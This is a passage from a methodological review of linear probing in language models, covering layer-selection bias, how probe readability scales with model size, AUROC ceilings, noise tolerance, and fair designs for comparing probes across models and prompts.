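But the random control wasn't quite fair, because the trained probe was chosen as the best across 80 layers. A matching control would draw a random direction at every layer and report the best score. That score might be well above 0.517, since a random direction can pick up a real difference between the two sets of prompts. Selection also makes small differences hard to interpret, such as the third- and fourth-best probes' scores of 0.795 and 0.794.

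A fixed rule for which layer to probe avoids the bias that comes from picking each model's best-scoring layer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) always probed the middle layer of Pythia models. It found probes near chance at 160 and 410 million parameters, and similar final accuracies, between 0.65 and 0.71, for sizes from one billion upwards. A fixed rule can still favour one model if the information appears at different relative depths. Choosing the layer separately for each model, using only the training prompts, deals with both problems.

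### Does readability improve with size?

The largest comparison of problem difficulty avoids the label problem by giving every model the same target. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on 60 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The probes predicted how difficult people had found problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) and from Codeforces, a programming contest site. For a third set, the school-level mathematics problems in GSM8K, the difficulty ratings came from language models' success rates.

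The best rank correlations between predicted and actual difficulty were 0.88 for AMC, 0.81 for Codeforces and 0.58 for GSM8K. Lugoloobi and Russell fitted the remaining gap to a power law in the number of parameters N:

1 − correlation = C × N^(−α)

They found α = 0.045 for AMC, 0.066 for Codeforces and 0.020 for GSM8K. These effects are small. Increasing N 144-fold, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, reduces the gap by about 20% for AMC, 28% for Codeforces and 9% for GSM8K. Size explained only 40% of the variation in the logarithm of the gap for AMC and 12% for GSM8K.

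Within a family, the AMC scores often don't rise from one size to the next:

| Family | Parameters, in billions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 Instruct | 1, 3, 8, 70 | 0.826, 0.860, 0.864, 0.874 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32, 72 | 0.851, 0.841, 0.847, 0.849, 0.850, 0.880 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 32 | 0.837, 0.871, 0.852, 0.857, 0.852 |

Each figure is the highest cross-validated score over all layers and several token positions, so it includes some luck. With only 500 problems in the probing set, a correlation of 0.85 has a standard error of roughly 0.01. The score rises by no more than that from Llama's 8B model to its 70B model, and the 70B score is the highest from 80 layers instead of 32.

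Training can affect scores more than size does. On Codeforces, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.649 and the instruction-trained version scored 0.811. The instruction-trained 1B model scored 0.677, so the gap between sizes was smaller. Part of the gap between the two 70B versions may come from the chat format, which is less familiar to a base model. Comparing a small base model with a large chat model would therefore provide little evidence about the effect of size.

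Wu and Wei (2026) found a much stronger effect of size in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. They built six datasets with up to a million labels each, covering questions such as whether a statement is true or a request is harmful. The examples come in pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label, so a probe gains little from recognising a topic or style. They tested 20 base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, on fixed test sets of 36,000 examples.

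The study's main probe reads every layer at every token and takes the highest smoothed score. For true and false statements, its error, defined as 1 − AUROC, fell from 0.18 in Qwen2.5-0.5B to 0.056 in Qwen2.5-72B, or by about 14% with each doubling of model size. The error of a plain linear probe on the last token at a single layer also fell with model size, by about 17% per doubling when the probe had 100,000 labels.

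Doubling model size reduced the main probe's error by 24% in the Qwen3.5 family but only 7% in the Ministral 3 family. An effect of size measured in one family therefore doesn't reliably predict the effect in another.

The amount of training data changes the size of the gap as well. Wu and Wei describe the error with D labels as

floor + (0.5 − floor) × D₀ / (D + D₀)

where the floor is the lowest error that more labels can reach and D₀ is the number of labels that takes the probe halfway there. D₀ was 8,200 for the 0.5B model and 240 for the 72B model. With 1,000 labels, the formula gives AUROCs of about 0.54 and 0.86. With a million, they are 0.82 and 0.94. A study with 1,000 labels would thus find a gap of 0.32 between the models, and most of it would reflect how quickly the probes learn rather than how well the best available readout works.

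The 72B model has much wider activations, yet its probe needed far fewer labels. Extra width apparently does little harm when the relevant difference is large compared with the other variation in the activations.

Lower error doesn't necessarily mean a more explicit format, though. A larger model has learned more facts, and a probe can't read a statement's truth from the activations if the model never learned the fact. For one of the six datasets, on agreement with a user's false claims, Wu and Wei kept only facts that the 0.5B chat model had classified correctly. Error fell with model size there too, which suggests that learning more facts isn't the whole explanation. The control is imperfect, because random guessing would get both statements of a pair right a quarter of the time.

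The trend is similar for grammar. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tested probes on 25 models and 67 sets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Probes succeeded on 13.4% of the sets for Pythia-14M and 94.0% for Qwen3-14B, and model size was the best predictor of the success rate.

None of these labels is a model's own decision. The studies show that some properties of a text become more linearly readable in larger models, by an amount that varies with the property and the model family, but a decision could behave differently. Cox and colleagues predicted the answers of five models before the models reasoned, but their scores also depended on how each model answered, so the scores can't isolate the effect of size.

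### When scores approach the ceiling

AUROC can't exceed 1, so the same improvement looks smaller on a model that already scores well. Suppose a new prompt raises one model's AUROC from 0.80 to 0.88 and another's from 0.97 to 0.99. The first model gained more AUROC, but its error (1 − AUROC) fell by 40%, from 0.20 to 0.12, while the second model's fell by 67%, from 0.03 to 0.01.

Wu and Wei plot the error on a logarithmic scale for this reason. The AUROC scores of their seven Qwen2.5 models seem to level off as the models grow, while the errors lie close to a straight line on the logarithmic scale. But that scale also magnifies tiny differences near zero, where a few wrong labels or unusual prompts can account for most of the error. Reporting both scales lets readers see whether a conclusion depends on the choice of scale.

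Harder test items would help more. Wu and Wei found that on several public safety datasets a probe was already close to the maximum score after 32 labels, partly because individual words were enough to identify the answers. When every model scores 0.99 on a dataset, we can't learn much from it about how the models differ.

Another option is to measure how much noise the readout can tolerate. Suppose every activation lies at a distance m from the probe's boundary, on the correct side. The probe is 100% accurate whatever m is. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate lowers its accuracy to

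Φ(m/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Accuracy reaches 60% when σ is about 3.9m. For a model with m = 1 that happens at σ = 3.9, and for one with m = 3 at σ = 11.8, although the two had identical accuracy without noise.

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used this idea to follow OLMo-2 1B through its early training. Probes separated morally loaded sentences from neutral ones with about 95% accuracy by step 4,000, and accuracy barely changed over the next 32,000 steps. The critical noise is the noise level at which accuracy falls below 60%, so a low value means that the encoding is fragile. It continued to change after accuracy had levelled off.

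In the clearest test, Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned copies of one early checkpoint on moral stories, on repeated moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and on unrelated text.

| Fine-tuning text | Probe accuracy | Mean critical noise |
|---|---|---|
| Moral stories | 0.740 | 7.38 |
| Repeated moral statements | 0.750 | 5.63 |
| Unrelated text | 0.750 | 6.94 |

The three models have nearly the same accuracy, but the one trained on repeated statements seems more fragile. This is partly because its activations were about 10% smaller on average, so the same noise disturbed them more. In a finer analysis, its difference from the story-trained model was 1.34 before correcting for activation size and 0.44 afterwards. The 95% interval for the corrected difference is 0.01 to 0.91, which barely excludes zero.

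The correction had an even larger effect on the results over training. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, the uncorrected critical noise fell from 18.3 to 4.7. After each layer's activations were scaled to the same root mean square, it rose only slightly, from 13.8 to 15.0. Most of the change that accuracy had supposedly missed therefore came from the size of the activations. Noise tolerance can still distinguish models with equal accuracy, but only one marginal comparison supports this.

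This correction doesn't account for differences in model width. An activation with d numbers and a root mean square of 1 has length √d. If the distance between the classes is the same fraction of that length in Llama 3 8B (d = 4,096) and Qwen2.5-0.5B (d = 896), it is √(4,096/896), or about 2.1, times as large in Llama. Noise of strength σ in each coordinate shifts a unit-length probe's score by the same typical amount in both models, so Llama would tolerate about twice as much noise even though its classes were no further apart relative to the activations' length. Dividing the critical noise by √d removes this effect.

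### Retrained probes and fixed probes

When prompts are compared on the same model, differences in width and depth don't affect the comparison, but how the probe is trained does. Training a new probe for each prompt tests whether the decision is linearly readable under that prompt, while applying one trained probe to all the prompts tests whether the decision can be read along the same direction.

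Suppose a model's activations have two numbers, and that two wordings of the same request produce these averages:

| Wording | Model will answer "yes" | Model will answer "no" |
|---|---|---|
| First | (2, 2) | (−2, −2) |
| Second | (2, −2) | (−2, 2) |

A difference-of-means probe trained on the first wording has direction (4, 4). Under the second wording, it gives both groups a score of zero, so its AUROC is about 0.5. A probe retrained on the second wording has direction (4, −4) and separates the groups easily. The first coordinate separates "yes" from "no" under both wordings, so these results don't show that the model uses unrelated directions for the decision. The first probe failed because it also relied on the second coordinate, whose meaning changed. A probe trained on both wordings together has direction (4, 0) and works for each.

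The results of the two tests are most informative side by side:

| Retrained probe | Fixed probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High AUROC | High AUROC and accuracy | The same direction and threshold work for both prompts |
| High AUROC | High AUROC, poor accuracy | The direction still works, but all the scores have shifted |
| High AUROC | AUROC near 0.5 | The decision is readable, but not along the original direction |
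| High AUROC | AUROC far below 0.5 | The direction has reversed, for instance because the options swapped letters |
| AUROC near 0.5 | AUROC near 0.5 | No linear readout found under the new prompt |
| AUROC near 0.5 | High AUROC | The new probe had too little data or failed to train |

The last row can't mean that a linear encoding is absent, since the fixed probe reads the decision linearly and works. In the third row, training a probe on several prompts and testing it on another can show whether a shared direction exists. The first row is the best evidence for a stable encoding, but a word that accompanies the decision under both prompts would produce the same result.

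Prompts can change how easily a probe can read a property, even when they add no information about it. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (Saglam, Kassianik et al., 2025) examines 11 models on six scientific topics. Classes became more linearly separable in deeper layers. They also became more separable under prompts that elicit structured reasoning, even when the surface content stayed the same.

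An instruction that is identical in every prompt can't by itself reveal which class a prompt belongs to. If adding one makes the classes more separable, the cause must be a change in format or attention carrying more of the relevant information to the probed position. When the probe's target is a decision, an instruction to reason carefully may also change what the model decides, so the researcher has to collect new labels and correct for the new base rate before comparing the scores.

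Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, provide an example of a fixed probe. They trained probes to separate true from false statements in the middle and later layers of two models, using 1,600 statements without any chat formatting. They then applied the same probes under several prompts. The AUROCs, averaged over layers, were:

| Prompt | Qwen3-14B | Llama 3.3 70B |
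|---|---|---|
| Statement alone | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| No system prompt | 0.978 | 0.982 |
| Generic system prompt | 0.975 | 0.984 |
| System prompt for an invented AI, PRISM-4 | 0.966 | 0.984 |

The scores fall by about 0.02 once the statement is no longer presented alone, and the choice of system prompt (the instructions placed before the user's message) makes little further difference. The truth direction therefore still works well in both models under these changes.

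The 1.000 in the first row is a poor baseline because it equals the probes' score on their training data. When Nutter and colleagues trained on three of the four kinds of statement and tested on the fourth, the mean AUROC was 0.947 for Qwen and 0.966 for Llama. The worst single result for Qwen was 0.615. They had planned to discard layers with a training AUROC below 0.95, but they seem to have discarded none, because the number they kept matches the number of layers deep enough to qualify. They couldn't use training scores to identify the layers where the probe generalised poorly.

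Fine-tuning made the choice of prompt matter much more. In one set of experiments, copies of Qwen3-14B were trained on invented documents, and the resulting change was then strengthened by half. The original probe still scored 0.994 on statements alone, but only 0.870 with the generic system prompt and 0.797 with the PRISM-4 prompt. Testing only on statements alone would have made the probe seem almost unaffected by fine-tuning. The lower scores could mean either that truth became harder to read or that it moved to another direction. Retraining the probe under the PRISM-4 prompt would distinguish the two.

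### Designing a fair comparison

A fair comparison uses the same set of prompts for every model and wording. The researcher labels each prompt with each model's own decision and reports how often the models agree. Where they agree, the labels are identical, so scoring the probes on those prompts removes differences in base rate and target. Those prompts may be easier than the rest, so the researcher should also report scores on the full set.

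For a fair comparison, the probes then need either the same number of directions for each model or the same number of training prompts per weight. Learning curves can show whether the ranking depends on this choice. Layer, token position and regularisation strength must be chosen using only the training folds. An 80-layer model still has more layers to choose from, but lucky scores on the test prompts can no longer influence that choice and inflate its result.

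Because both probes face the same prompts, their difference has a smaller error than two separate scores would suggest. Suppose one probe predicts its model's decision correctly on 900 of 1,000 prompts and the other on 880. Treating the scores as independent gives the difference of 2 points a standard error of 1.4, and a 95% interval from −0.7 to 4.7. Now suppose that only the first probe is right on 60 prompts and only the second on 40. The standard error of the difference is then

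√(60 + 40 − 20²/1,000) / 1,000

or 1.0 points, and the interval runs from just above 0 to 4.0. For AUROC, the researcher can resample the prompts many times and recompute both scores on each sample.

Each model and prompt also needs its own baselines. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) used attention probes to predict whether a conversation was high-stakes, and compared the probes with asking the model directly.

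| Model | Probe AUROC | Asking the model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.887 | 0.877 | +0.010 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.916 | 0.929 | −0.013 |

The probe's score rose with model size, but the model's own answers improved more, so the probe went from slightly better than those answers to slightly worse. For a decision, the corresponding baselines are the logit margin and a text-only classifier trained on each model's own labels. If the text-only score rises as much as the probe's, the larger model's decisions are easier to predict from the wording, and the probe's higher score is not evidence of a more explicit encoding.

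An interval computed over prompts does not measure how much models of the same size vary. Raja and Vats (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, reported "a consistent improvement with model scale" from three models in which probes identified the type of task with 67%, 60% and 73% accuracy, in order of size. The mid-sized model scored lowest, and three models could easily produce such a pattern by chance.

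Using several datasets helps because model sizes can be compared within each one. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) ranked the sizes in four families of vision models separately within each of 18 datasets. It found no significant effect of size on the gain from probing, with p-values from 0.189 to 0.890, but noted that having so few sizes limited the test's power. Supporting a general claim about larger models requires testing several families, ideally with more than one training run at each size, since two runs with the same design can produce different activations.
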